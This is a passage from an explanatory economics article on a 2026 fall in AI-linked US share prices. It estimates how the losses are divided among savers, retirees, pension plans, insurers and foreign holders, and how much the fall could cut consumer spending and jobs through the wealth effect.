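The starting weight matters because a company's weight in the index shrinks when its shares fall faster than the index. Nvidia's weight was 7.55 per cent at the end of July, which gives 7.55 × 0.475, or 3.6 of the 11.6 points. But its shares rose faster than the index between July and October, so its weight was higher when the fall began.

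Phillips's saver, who had about $50,000 in Nvidia out of $1 million in an S&P 500 fund after the fall, provides a way to estimate Nvidia's October weight. On 6 October the Nvidia holding would have been worth $50,000 ÷ 0.525, or about $95,000, and the whole investment $1 million ÷ 0.884, or about $1.13 million, which makes Nvidia 8.4 per cent of the fund. Nvidia's $950 billion gain on 23 November implies a peak value of about $5.8 trillion, a little over 8 per cent of the index.

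| Nvidia's weight | Date | Points of the index's 11.6 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 November, after the fall | 2.4 (too low, because the weight had already shrunk) |
| 7.55% | End of July | 3.6 |
| 8.4% | 6 October (estimate) | 4.0 |

Carbonaro reports that Alphabet's Class A shares fell 23.7 per cent and Meta's 24.1 per cent over the same period. At their July weights of about 5.8 and 2 per cent, these declines took another 1.4 and 0.5 points off the index. The three companies together account for about half of the index's fall.

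By mid-November, Nvidia's stock had fallen 31.9 per cent. At a weight of 8.4 per cent, it accounted for 2.7 percentage points of the index's 3.3 per cent loss. Index savers had been well protected because the other 499 or so companies had barely moved on average.

That protection failed in the week to 20 November. According to the market newsletter *Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026), the index lost 651 points that week, or 8.6 per cent. The technology sector fell 12.2 per cent and accounted for 340 of those points. The other ten sectors accounted for 312 points. None of them rose, and on these figures they fell by about 6.5 per cent on average. Some of them include AI-exposed companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, but the ten also include banks, food companies and drug makers. Nvidia, which had a smaller weight by then, accounted for only about 1.4 of the 8.6 percentage points.

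Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund on 6 October had therefore lost $11,600 by 20 November. Among the savers described earlier, losses on US shares alone reduced the savings of a young worker in a target-date fund by about 6 per cent and those of a saver near retirement by about 4 per cent. They reduced the value of a British or European saver's world fund by about 7 per cent in dollars. Foreign shares and exchange rates also affected each saver's total loss. If the dollar loses 5 per cent against the pound while the S&P 500 loses 11.6 per cent, a British holder of the index loses 16 per cent in pounds.

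### Dividing a $1 trillion loss

Rosenthal and Burke's look-through estimates show roughly how any fall in US shares would be divided among their final owners. The table below replaces their foreign share with 18 per cent, to count only portfolio investors, and scales up the American rows to make up the difference. It also splits retirement money between defined-benefit plans and individual savers. Defined-benefit plans have a bit over a quarter of American retirement assets but hold a smaller proportion of them in US shares, so the table gives them about a seventh of the retirement total.

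| Holder | Loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 401(k)s, IRAs and similar accounts | $350bn | The savers |
| US taxable accounts | $340bn | The investors, including founders |
| Foreign investors | $180bn | Savers, pension funds and governments abroad |
| Non-profits and others | $70bn | Universities, charities and the people they pay for |
| Defined-benefit plans | $60bn | Employers and taxpayers |
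| Total | $1,000bn | |

Each row could be off by several points, partly because the underlying split dates from 2019. The division of losses also varies by company. Bomey reports that Nvidia lost at least $2.5 trillion in market value. Huang's family owns 3.3 per cent of the company, so its share of that loss was more than $80 billion.

The US Treasury bears part of the loss too, although it owns none of the shares. Savers pay income tax when they take money out of a traditional 401(k). If a saver's tax rate in retirement is 22 per cent, a $1,000 loss in the account cuts the saver's spending money by $780 and the Treasury's future revenue by $220. Investors in taxable accounts will owe less tax on their gains, or can use losses to offset gains elsewhere. Savers with a Roth account, who paid the tax when they put the money in, bear the whole loss.

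American households bear about $690 billion of the $1 trillion loss through their own accounts. Edward Wolff estimates that the richest tenth own 84 per cent of household shares, counting 401(k)s, which would make their loss $580 billion. Spread over roughly 134 million households, the average loss is about $43,000 in the richest tenth and $900 in the rest. For the whole $8 trillion lost by 20 November, the averages are about $350,000 and $7,300. Many households in the lower group own no shares, so the average loss among those that do is higher.

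### Large losses and painful ones

The households that lose the most dollars are often the ones that can best afford the loss. The three households below are hypothetical, and each held the stated amount in shares when prices fell by 11.6 per cent.

| Household | In shares | Loss | What the loss amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive aged 50 with $20 million | $14,000,000 | $1,624,000 | 8 per cent of their wealth, with over $18 million left |
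| Retired couple with $600,000 in savings and a $350,000 house | $300,000 | $34,800 | Nearly a year and a half of the $24,000 they withdraw each year |
| Worker aged 30 with $30,000 in a target-date fund | $27,000 | $3,130 | Under three weeks' pay on a $60,000 salary |

The executive lost about twice as large a share of total wealth as the retired couple, whose house kept its value. Yet the executive can keep living the same way, while the couple may have to spend less for years. The worker lost a tenth of the account but has more than thirty years of pay to come, and most of the money the account will hold at retirement has not been paid in yet.

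Losses matter most for people who will need the money soon and have no other source of it. Workers in their late fifties and early sixties are the clearest case, since their balances are near their peak. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the average 401(k) millionaire at Fidelity is 58, and that there were 769,000 of them in June. Younger people can be in the same position if they planned to sell soon. Someone who kept a house deposit in an S&P 500 fund had 11.6 per cent less of it in late November, and could not wait ten years for it to recover.

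How much investors lose also depends on how long they have held their shares. By a rough calculation, on 20 November the S&P 500 was still about 1 per cent above its level at the end of 2025, even after falling 11.6 per cent from its October record. Someone who had invested in January and left the money alone was roughly back where they started, while someone who had invested near the record had lost nearly the full 11.6 per cent.

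### Two retirees with the same average return

Retirees who sell shares regularly also face what financial planners call sequence-of-returns risk, meaning that the order of good and bad years matters as well as the average return.

Suppose Ann and Ben each retire with $500,000 in a share fund and withdraw $30,000 at the start of every year for ten years. Both earn 10 per cent in nine of the years and lose 30 per cent in the other, but Ann's loss comes in the first year and Ben's in the last. Without the withdrawals, both would end with about $825,000.

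| End of year | Ann (fall in year 1) | Ben (fall in year 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $329,000 | $517,000 |
| 5 | $329,000 | $604,000 |
| 9 | $328,000 | $731,000 |
| 10 | $328,000 | $491,000 |

Ben ends with $163,000 more than Ann because he has to sell fewer fund shares to withdraw the same amount. If a fund share costs $100 at the start, both begin with 5,000. At the start of the second year, Ann has to sell 429 shares at $70 to raise $30,000, while Ben sells 273 at $110. After ten years the price is $165 for both, but Ann has 1,985 shares left and Ben has 2,972. Ann's balance never recovers in this example because, once it falls to about $329,000, a 10 per cent return only just replaces what she takes out.

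The example is harsher than most retirements because both retirees keep all their money in shares and withdraw 6 per cent of their starting balance. A typical target-date fund holds about half its money in shares at retirement, which roughly halves the initial loss.

The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 has so far done little damage of this kind. A retiree who sold $2,500 of an S&P 500 fund on 20 November would have received about $140 more for the same fund shares on 4 December. The damage would be much larger if prices fell further and stayed low for several years while the retiree kept selling. American shares went through such a period in the ten years after June 1965, when their prices fell far behind consumer prices.

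### Why a young saver may gain

Unlike Ann, a worker who is still saving ends up with less after a late fall than after an early one. A worker who starts with nothing and puts $5,000 into the same fund at the start of each year has about $82,900 after ten years with Ann's sequence of returns. With Ben's, the worker has about $55,800, because most of the money went in at high prices shortly before the fall.

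Andreas Fagereng, Matthieu Gomez, Émilien Gouin-Bonenfant and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory in *Asset-Price Redistribution*. They ask how much a change in price helps or harms a person when the dividends and other income from the asset stay the same. Their answer depends on what the person buys and sells, and not directly on how much the person owns:

Gain = the sum over all years of (shares sold − shares bought) × (change in price), with later years discounted

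If a fund share falls from $100 to $70 for a year and its dividends do not change, a retiree who sells 100 shares that year receives $3,000 less and a worker who buys 100 pays $3,000 less, so the retiree's loss equals the worker's gain. An investor who neither buys nor sells sees a 30 per cent loss on the statement but receives the same dividends and can buy the same things as before. In this theory, a price change that leaves income unchanged moves purchasing power between sellers and buyers but destroys none of it.

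Fagereng and colleagues applied the formula to individual records for the whole population of Norway from 1994 to 2019, when asset prices rose strongly. They found that the rise transferred purchasing power from the young to the old and from the poor to the wealthy, because older and richer groups were more often sellers. Housing is the main form of wealth in Norway, so the size of these transfers is a poor guide to the effects of changes in American share prices. But the direction should be similar, because American workers also buy shares when young and sell them when they retire.

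By this reasoning, the AI boom made investing more expensive for young savers. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the S&P 500 had risen by just over 50 per cent in five years, which made 401(k) millionaires of many people in their fifties but raised the price of the shares that new workers were buying with their contributions. A fall would partly reverse both effects. It could also make homes in San Francisco cheaper for people whose income does not depend on the AI industry. Carbonaro quotes an estate agent who attributes rapid growth in the city's luxury housing market to new AI wealth.

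### When a lower price is not a bargain

The theory's main limit is that it holds dividends fixed. Share prices can fall because investors demand a higher return on the same profits, or because they expect lower profits. Young savers gain only in the first case.

If a share pays the same dividend every year forever, its price is that dividend divided by the return investors demand. A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 when investors demand 5 per cent. The table shows two ways its price could fall to $75.

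| | Investors demand a higher return | Investors expect lower profits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dividend | $5.00 | $3.75 |
| Return demanded | 6.67% | 5% |
| New price | $75 | $75 |
| Yearly income from $1,000 of new savings | $66.67, up from $50 | $50, as before |
| Investor who never sells | Still gets $5 a share | Loses $1.25 a share every year |
| Investor who sells now | Loses $25 a share | Loses $25 a share |

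If profits disappoint, a worker who buys at $75 gets no bargain, because the lower price matches the lower profits. The worker also loses money on any shares already in the account. Weak profits tend to come with weak hiring, which matters more to a 30-year-old than the value of a $30,000 fund.

The evidence from the autumn fits both explanations. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.08 per cent on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). When safe bonds pay more, investors demand higher returns from shares too, which would help explain why every sector fell in the worst week. But much of the news was about AI profits: the opposition to data centres, the questions about Nvidia's accounting, and OpenAI's revenue. Higher interest rates alone cannot plausibly explain why Nvidia's shares fell much further than the market. Lower expected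 profits probably caused most of the fall in AI companies' shares, and that part of the fall is not a discount for a young saver.

Index fund savers have some protection if AI profits move from one company to another. If Nvidia has to charge less for its chips, Microsoft and Amazon pay less for them, and the fund owns all three. Customers in other industries may also gain from cheaper AI. The market roughly followed this pattern until mid-November. The fund does not protect savers if none of the companies ever earns the profits, or if the whole benefit goes to customers as lower prices.

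### People who had already sold

Investors who sold at the October record kept the money their buyers paid. Someone who sold $10,000 of Nvidia shares on 6 October and held the cash avoided a $4,750 loss by 20 November, and the buyer bore that loss instead. The Gates Foundation had sold the last of its Microsoft shares by the spring, so it no longer held any that could lose value.

Insiders and early investors often sell during a boom because much of their wealth is in one company. Huang, for example, sold six million Nvidia shares in 2025 for more than $1 billion under a prearranged plan. That was well under 1 per cent of his holding, so he still had far more to lose than he had taken out. The founders of the largest AI companies mostly still hold their blocks, so they lost wealth when the shares fell. Early employees and venture capital funds are harder to track because most of them never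 have to report their sales.

Companies that sell new shares at high prices also pass part of a later loss to the buyers. For example, a company with 100 shares and a business really worth $100 might sell 50 new shares to enthusiastic investors at $2 each. It would then have a $100 business and $100 in cash, so each of its 150 shares would be worth about $1.33. When the price fell to that level, the new investors would have lost about $33. The old shareholders would have gained the same amount, because their shares would have been worth only $1 each without the sale.

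Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its IPO on 19 November. They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next, according to Bomey, and traded below $83 early on 24 November. Someone who bought at the high and held until the close on 20 November lost 23 per cent, and most of that loss was a gain for whoever sold at that price. Anthropic keeps the money it raised at the IPO price, whatever the shares do later. Whether the buyers lose over a longer period depends on what Anthropic earns.

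When a company buys back its own shares at a high price, the investors who sell gain at the expense of those who stay. Two weeks before the record, Nvidia announced a $150 billion increase in its buyback programme, which took the total to $235 billion, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Every $1 billion it spent at the October peak bought shares that were worth $525 million on 20 November, and the sellers gained the difference. A programme of this size takes years to complete, so Nvidia can have spent only a small part of it at the peak.

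When a company buys back its shares, an index fund sells a few of its own to keep owning the same fraction of the company, so it gains or loses little from the buyback. But the fund sells only after the index provider updates its count of the company's shares, usually once a quarter. If the price has fallen by then, the fund's savers get less for those shares than the people who sold to the company directly.

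Short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, profited from the fall. Their gains don't reduce the total in the earlier table, because the buyer of each share they sold lost the same amount, and the original lender also lost on the share it had lent.

### People who promised a fixed sum

When the investments of a defined-benefit pension plan fall, its members' pensions don't change, and someone else has to make up the difference. Suppose a plan owes pensions worth $100 million in today's money and holds $90 million of assets, including $40 million of shares. If the shares fall by 11.6 per cent, the plan loses $4.6 million, about 5 per cent of its assets, and its shortfall grows by almost half, from $10 million to $14.6 million.

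At a private American company, the employer has to close the gap, generally over about fifteen years, and its shareholders pay through lower profits. Many of those shareholders are index savers, so they bear a little of the loss on other people's pensions in addition to their own losses. If the employer goes bankrupt, a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, takes over the plan and pays pensions up to a legal limit, mainly with premiums from other employers.

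Taxpayers back most state and local government pensions, which have no such insurer. These plans usually average their investment results over several years before raising contributions. If share prices recover in the meantime, taxpayers may pay little. If they don't, the losses lead to higher taxes, fewer public services or smaller pay rises for public employees years after the crash. Members can lose too. Wisconsin reduces earlier pension increases after bad investment years, and Detroit cut the pensions of many former city workers after its bankruptcy in 2013.

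Higher interest rates help some employers at the same time. A pension due in 2046 costs less to provide for today if bonds pay 5 per cent than if they pay 4. For a plan whose payments are on average about twelve years away, a rise of half a percentage point in yields cuts the value of its promises by roughly 6 per cent, or $6 million of the $100 million in the example. That would more than cover the loss on its shares. Private plans value their promises using bond yields, so their accounts would show this improvement. Public plans in the United States mostly use the return they hope to earn, around 7 per cent, so their reported shortfalls would grow.

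British defined-benefit plans have little at stake in AI shares, because most are closed to new members and hold mainly bonds. Dutch workers and pensioners, however, will bear more of a fall in American technology shares than they used to, because the Netherlands has to move its large workplace pensions by the start of 2028 to a system that ties members' pensions much more closely to investment returns.

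Life insurers make similar promises to individual savers. Some American annuities let customers invest in share funds while guaranteeing them an income for life. An insurer might promise $5,000 a year to a customer with $100,000. If a crash empties the account after fifteen years instead of twenty-five, the insurer has to pay the $5,000 from its own money for ten extra years, provided the customer lives that long. Such guarantees hurt several insurers in 2008, including the Hartford, which took $3.4 billion from the US government's bank rescue programme.

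Many newer annuities promise only partial protection. In a common version, the insurer absorbs the first 10 per cent of any fall in an index over a set term, and the customer gives up part of any large gain in return. If the index ended the term down 11.6 per cent, the customer would lose only 1.6 per cent. The insurer usually buys options on the S&P 500 to cover its share of the loss, so most of the other 10 points would fall on the banks and trading firms that sold the options, or on whoever they had hedged with.

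## How much less do people spend when their shares fall?

People who own shares tend to spend less after prices fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Most recent estimates of the drop range from about 1 to 5 cents a year for each dollar lost, so a $10 trillion loss would cut American spending by $100 billion to $500 billion a year. The low end would be hard to notice in an economy where households spend about $22.5 trillion a year. The high end would seriously hurt the economy, and some people who own no shares would lose their jobs.

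### From a smaller balance to a smaller shopping bill

Suppose a couple with $500,000 in shares loses $50,000. Their pay and bills haven't changed, so they don't have to spend less this month. But they were counting on that money for later, so they now have to save more or expect to live on less. They might put off buying a new car or take a cheaper holiday.

How much people cut their spending depends on how long the money has to last. Someone who wants it to last for ever can spend only what it earns after inflation. If that is 3 per cent a year, losing $100 reduces their spending by $3 a year. A retiree who plans to use up the same $100 over 20 years could have spent about $6.70 a year, so the loss should reduce their yearly spending by more than twice as much.

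The extra yearly spending that follows one extra dollar of wealth is the marginal propensity to consume, or MPC. The wealth effect is then a single multiplication:

Change in yearly spending = change in share wealth × MPC

The table applies the formula to a $10 trillion loss. The comparison uses the US consumption figure for the third quarter of 2026 from economist Menzie Chinn's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026).

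| MPC | Cut in yearly spending | As a share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $100bn | 0.4% |
| 2.7 cents | $270bn | 1.2% |
| 3.2 cents | $320bn | 1.4% |
| 5 cents | $500bn | 2.2% |

Households cut back gradually, over a year or two. If prices stay down, their spending then stays $320 billion a year below what it otherwise would have been, rather than falling by another $320 billion each year.

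The formula uses the loss to households, which is less than the fall in market value that newspapers report, because American households bear roughly $690 billion of every $1 trillion lost on US shares. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, multiplies a 30 per cent market fall, worth $24 trillion, by 3 cents per dollar and gets a cut in spending of $720 billion a year, or a bit more than 2 per cent of GDP. Baker thinks that this and the end of the AI investment boom would almost certainly cause a recession. Counting only the shares that American households own, the cut is still about $500 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of GDP.

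On the same basis, the autumn fall had cost American households about $5.5 trillion by 20 November. At 3.2 cents per dollar lost, spending would have dropped by about $175 billion a year, or 0.8 per cent, if prices had stayed at that level. The partial recovery by 4 December reduced that to about $100 billion. Consumption grew by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), so a drop of this size would slow spending growth without reversing it.

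### Why cause is hard to show

Share prices and spending tend to rise together, but that alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so they often rise before pay and jobs do. If people learn in January that the economy will boom in the autumn, shares go up in January. Workers who expect a pay rise may start spending more at the same time, even if they own no shares. A simple comparison would attribute that extra spending to higher share prices, when the expected boom caused both.

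Central banks create the opposite problem. If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates whenever shares fall, and cheaper loans keep people spending, a strong wealth effect could fail to show up in the national figures.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided both problems by comparing US counties. A national boom or a rate cut reaches every county, but a rise in share prices enriches some counties much more than others. They estimated each county's share wealth from the dividends its residents reported on their tax returns, and added an estimate for retirement accounts. They multiplied the total by the market's return, adjusted for how risky the residents' portfolios were likely to be.

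Suppose workers in two counties each earn a total of $1 billion a year, and residents own $4 billion of shares in one county and $1 billion in the other. If the market rises by 10 per cent, the first county gains $400 million and the second $100 million, a difference equal to 30 per cent of a year's wages. Based on the study's estimates, payroll would grow about 0.65 percentage points more in the first county than in the second over the next seven quarters, and the number of jobs about 0.23 percentage points more.

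The three economists estimated spending from payroll at businesses that sell only to local people, such as restaurants, using earlier estimates of how much of each dollar spent locally goes to wages and how much further local spending it generates. They estimated an MPC of 3.2 cents a year, two years after the change in share prices.

The main doubt is whether rich counties react differently to national news for some other reason. That seems less likely because the richer counties were not already growing faster before share prices rose, and industries that sell to the whole country did not hire more there, as they probably would have if those counties were simply booming. This is the best evidence on cause, but it predates the AI boom. In parts of California today, the same people own the shares and work for the companies, so a fall would hit their wealth and pay together, making the two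 effects much harder to separate.

Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi used Swedish records of what each household owned, which the government kept because it used to tax wealth. They compared people whose portfolios happened to do better or worse in the same year. The wealthiest 30 per cent, who own most of the shares, spent about 3 cents of each dollar gained, close to the American county figure, while the poorer half spent about 23 cents.

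A household with few savings has more uses for a small windfall and less to fall back on after a loss. But the poorer half of households own so few shares that their response has little effect on the total. If they held 2 per cent of all shares, their spending response of 23 cents per dollar would add less than half a cent to the national average.

### Has the effect grown or shrunk?

*It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* (Ma, 2025) reports an estimate by Bernard Yaros, an economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics. He estimates that spending changes by 5 cents for each dollar change in share wealth, up from under 2 cents in 2010. Yaros expects the figure to rise further as retirees, who live on their savings, become a larger part of the population. Phones also carry market news to people faster than before.

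These reasons could explain an increase, but populations age slowly, and it is hard to see how ageing and phones could have more than doubled the figure in fifteen years. Ma also gives a version of the estimate that doesn't match 5 cents per dollar, in which a 1 per cent rise in share wealth raises spending by 0.05 per cent. Households' shares are worth more than two years of their spending, so that is only about 2 cents per dollar. Yaros probably did mean 5 cents, because he estimated that a year's gains in technology shares raised spending by nearly $250 billion, which at 5 cents per dollar requires gains of about $5 trillion. JPMorgan's analysts found gains of about that size in 30 AI-linked shares over the same year, but estimated that they raised spending by $180 billion, or 3.6 cents per dollar.

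Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), working at the Federal Reserve, found in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* that the MPC, the amount people spend from each extra dollar of wealth, had fallen. They related national consumption in the US to national income and wealth. Their equation fitted well from 1964 to 2011, with an MPC of 3.5 cents for wealth of all kinds, including houses, but it overpredicted spending by about 4.5 per cent on average between 2012 and 2019. Allowing the MPC to change in 2012 removed most of the error, and the estimate fell from 3.3 to 2.7 cents.

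They attribute the decline to the rich owning a larger share of wealth. They estimated an MPC of 0.8 cents for the top fifth of households by income and 7.5 cents for everyone else. The national MPC is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of wealth, so it falls from 3.4 cents to 2.7 cents when the top fifth's share rises from 61 to 72 per cent. The shift in ownership accounts for about 94 per cent of the decline.

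Beach and colleagues estimate that people spend only slightly more than 1 cent per extra dollar of share wealth, compared with about 5 cents for housing. Dean Baker and Jason Furman, a former White House economist, disagreed this November about the size of the effect for shares. By Baker's account, Furman argues that it has been only 1 cent since the pandemic, because a much bigger effect should have pushed consumption to an unusually high percentage of GDP, and it hasn't. Baker replies that the cost of buying a home has risen about 20 per cent more than rents since the pandemic. If buyers regard the extra cost as spending, although the official statistics count it as investment or leave it out, consumption would be $530 billion higher, or 1.6 per cent of GDP.

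This reply is speculative, as Baker says. The 1-cent estimate also looks less like a post-pandemic oddity because Beach and colleagues had already found nearly the same number in earlier data. But their study uses national totals, so a central bank that cushions every fall could have hidden part of the effect. The county estimate avoids that problem. An effect of 1 to 3 cents seems more likely than 5.

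For the largest AI companies, the fall in spending per dollar lost may be towards the bottom of that range, because founders hold so much of the stock. If Mark Zuckerberg lost $50 billion on Meta, he probably wouldn't cut his spending by $1.6 billion.

Wider share ownership could make the drop in spending larger or smaller. More than half of Americans who earn between $30,000 and $79,999 now invest, according to a survey that Ma cites, and people with modest incomes react strongly to losses. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes a model in which wider ownership reduces the drop in spending, because each owner holds less and borrows less to buy shares. That result depends heavily on the borrowing, and ordinary retirement savers don't borrow to invest.

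### A fall of 25, 35 or 50 per cent

*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a September paper by two economists at the Atlanta Fed, considers much larger falls in share prices than this autumn's. It combines data on how much wealth households have, how much of it is in shares, and how much their yearly spending changes for each dollar change in the value of those shares (the marginal propensity to consume, or MPC). A group with $100 of wealth, half of it in shares, would lose $12.50 if share prices fell by a quarter. With an MPC of 2 cents, it would spend 25 cents a year less.

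Mitra and Rapach modelled falls of 25, 35 and 50 per cent in the S&P 500. They chose 25 per cent as the threshold for a serious risk, and by their count the index has fallen by more than that five times since the mid-20th century. They project cuts in consumption that are large by historical standards and big enough to affect whether the economy goes into recession.

They also find that consumption has become more responsive to share wealth over time. This can be consistent with Beach and colleagues, because spending can react less to each dollar of share wealth but more to each 1 per cent change in share prices. US shares were worth about 1.7 times a year's consumption in 2010 and are worth about 3.6 times now, so a 10 per cent fall destroys more than twice as much wealth relative to spending. That increase far outweighs the one-fifth drop in the MPC.

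The next table shows how much less people would spend after the same three falls under different MPCs. It assumes that American households own about $55 trillion of US shares and that everyone has the same MPC, which is cruder than the Atlanta Fed's method.

| Fall in share prices | Households' loss | Cut in consumption at 1 cent | At 2.7 cents | At 3.2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
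| 25% | $14tn | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 35% | $19tn | 0.9% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 50% | $28tn | 1.2% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

Americans' spending fell by a little over 1 per cent after inflation in 2009, when millions lost their jobs. The percentages in the table are not directly comparable with that fall, because they are cuts from a total that normally grows. A cut of 3.9 per cent spread over two years would take about 2 percentage points a year from growth, which was recently 2.5 per cent a year. Only the case in the bottom right-hand corner, where prices halve and the MPC is 5 cents, would be enough by itself to make spending shrink.

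The dot-com crash gives some support for this. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, yet consumption grew in each of those years. But deep interest rate cuts, tax cuts and rising house prices all helped, and shares were a smaller part of household wealth, at 26 per cent of net worth in 2000 compared with 31 per cent now, according to Econbrowser.

Spending would also grow more slowly if share prices merely stopped rising. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) of the French central bank estimate that rising household wealth produced about half of the 2.1 per cent growth in US consumption in 2025. That half would disappear if share prices stayed flat.

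### Do the richest tenth do half the spending?

People who expect a large wealth effect often point out that the top tenth of American earners now account for half of consumer spending. The figure comes from the research firm Moody's Analytics, which said the share reached a record in the second quarter of 2025. Outlets such as Axios have repeated it (*Wall Street is wary of stocks beating the economy*, 2025).

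Nobody records what every household buys, so researchers have to estimate spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households, while Moody's takes each group's income and subtracts what the group appears to have saved. Figures for the top fifth collected by the accounting firm RSM show that the two methods give very different answers.

| Estimate | Method | Top fifth's share of spending |
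|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024 | Survey of households | 36% |
| Dallas Fed, November 2025 | Income less saving, adjusted for taxes | 57% |
| Moody's Analytics | Income less saving, without that adjustment | 59% |

J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimates the top fifth's share of spending at nearly 40 per cent, close to the survey's figure. If either estimate is right, the top tenth cannot do half the spending, because the whole top fifth does less than half.

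Both methods have a known bias. Rich people are hard to recruit for surveys and forget some of what they buy, so surveys understate their spending. The subtraction method depends on separating what the rich saved from what their investments gained. The richest tenth own more than $100 trillion, so an error equal to 1 per cent of their wealth shifts their estimated spending by over $1 trillion, around 5 per cent of all US consumption.

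A rough check using figures in the same Axios article suggests that the top tenth of families account for about two-fifths of spending rather than half. In 2022 they received 52 per cent of income and saved 33 per cent of what they had after tax, while everybody else saved 2 per cent. Ignoring taxes, that makes the top tenth's share of spending 43 per cent (0.52 × 0.67, divided by that plus 0.48 × 0.98). Including taxes would lower the share, because the rich pay higher tax rates.

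The wealth effect depends on the size of the loss and the marginal propensity to consume, not on how much the losers were spending beforehand, so the argument about shares of spending matters less than it appears to. The figures that RSM takes from Beach and colleagues imply that the top fifth of households own about 81 per cent of share wealth. In a $10 trillion loss, they would lose $8.1 trillion and, at 0.8 cents for each dollar lost, cut their spending by about $65 billion. The other four-fifths would lose $1.9 trillion, less than a fifth of the total, but at 7.5 cents for each dollar lost they would cut their spending by about $140 billion, which is most of the overall cut.

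That split probably goes too far. The Swedish records suggest that well-off shareholders spend about 3 cents less per dollar lost, and at that rate the top fifth would cut spending by about $240 billion. But Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve said that an extra dollar matters less the more wealth somebody has, according to The Wealth Advisor.

In an analysis by Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, the bottom four-fifths by income, with incomes under about $175,000, have barely kept their spending in line with inflation, while the top fifth have increased theirs by more. Zandi worries that this growth depends on share prices holding up (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). If the top fifth supply nearly all the growth, a cut of 1 or 2 per cent in their spending could stop total spending from growing.

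### Money that people can't easily reach

About half of American households' US shares are in 401(k)s, IRAs and similar accounts. A saver who takes money out before age 59½ usually owes income tax and a 10 per cent penalty. Many savers also rarely check their balance, and those who don't know it has fallen have no reason to spend less.

The Swedish study supports this indirectly. Households spent much more out of dividends, which arrive as cash, than out of increases in the price of their shares. A 401(k) plan reinvests dividends, so savers don't receive them as cash.

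Savers can still react to a fall without touching the money already in their accounts, by putting in more from each pay cheque. Most seem to leave their automatic contributions unchanged.

The 3.2-cent estimate needs no reduction for retirement accounts, though. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues included those accounts in their measure of wealth, so the average already reflects any weaker response. If retirement money had an MPC of 1.6 cents, the rest would need one of about 4.9 cents to produce the same average. A lower MPC for retirement money would probably shift the spending cuts towards people with ordinary brokerage accounts.

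Older savers differ because they already live on the money. From the age of 73, Americans must withdraw a minimum amount each year from a traditional retirement account, based on its value at the end of the previous year. A 73-year-old with $500,000 has to withdraw about $18,900. If the balance were 11.6 per cent lower, the minimum would be about $16,700. Savers can take out more, but those who treat the minimum as their income would have $2,200 less to spend.

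The JPMorganChase Institute's *More U.S. households are supporting spending by drawing on investment wealth* finds that this group is growing, and Yaros's forecast of a rising MPC depends on the same trend. Retirement accounts may have weakened the wealth effect while their owners were working, but could strengthen it as those owners retire.

### From spending to jobs

When a shareholder cancels a restaurant meal, the restaurant loses the money, and if enough people cancel, a waiter who may own no shares loses a shift. The waiter then spends less at other businesses, so the total loss of income is larger than the original cut in spending.

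Chodorow-Reich and colleagues directly measured how changes in stock wealth affect jobs and wages. Most of the effect was in businesses that serve local customers and in home building. The people most at risk are therefore those who work near the shareholders, such as shop staff, cleaners and builders in prosperous towns.

Nationally, their estimates imply that a 20 per cent rise in share prices adds at least 0.7 per cent to hours worked and at least 1.7 per cent to total wages after two years, if the Fed does not respond. By the same estimates, a 20 per cent fall would remove hours equivalent to about a million full-time jobs. Total wages would fall by more than hours because employers also hold down pay, so people who keep their jobs also earn less. The effect could be larger today because share prices have risen much faster than wages since the study. Bigot and Espic note that the S&P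 500 gained around 80 per cent between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025.

In practice, the Fed would respond. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Fed's own model of the economy, which includes a rule for interest rates. In that model, the data-centre boom has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent together with the stock market boom that came with it. Unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower as a result. If both booms reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which Furman describes as nothing like a recession.

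The stock market matters as much as data-centre investment because much of that investment is spent on imports. Furman assumes that foreign suppliers provide 75 per cent of the extra investment, mostly computers, so much of any cut would fall on factories abroad. Restaurant meals and haircuts are produced in America, so a dollar less of ordinary consumption eliminates more American jobs than a dollar less spent on chips.

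The model leaves some things out and assumes that households do not panic. Econbrowser also expects the direct effect to be too small to cause a recession, but warns that a disorderly fall in share prices would reduce spending further by making people and firms more uncertain. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) points out that companies may spend less too. The Fed raised interest rates in September because inflation was above its target, and it might be slow to cut them to support share prices.

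A fall in share prices would reduce household spending less in Europe than in the United States. Shares make up nearly 40 per cent of gross household wealth in the United States but only 15 per cent in France, and many of the French holdings are in unlisted family businesses, according to Bigot and Espic. A French household that loses money on Nvidia through a world fund will usually lose only a small part of its wealth. The larger risk for European workers is lower exports, because American households account for much of the demand for them. A Bavarian carmaker, for example, could cut shifts if Americans bought fewer cars after losing money on shares.

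## When does a fall in share prices endanger the financial system?

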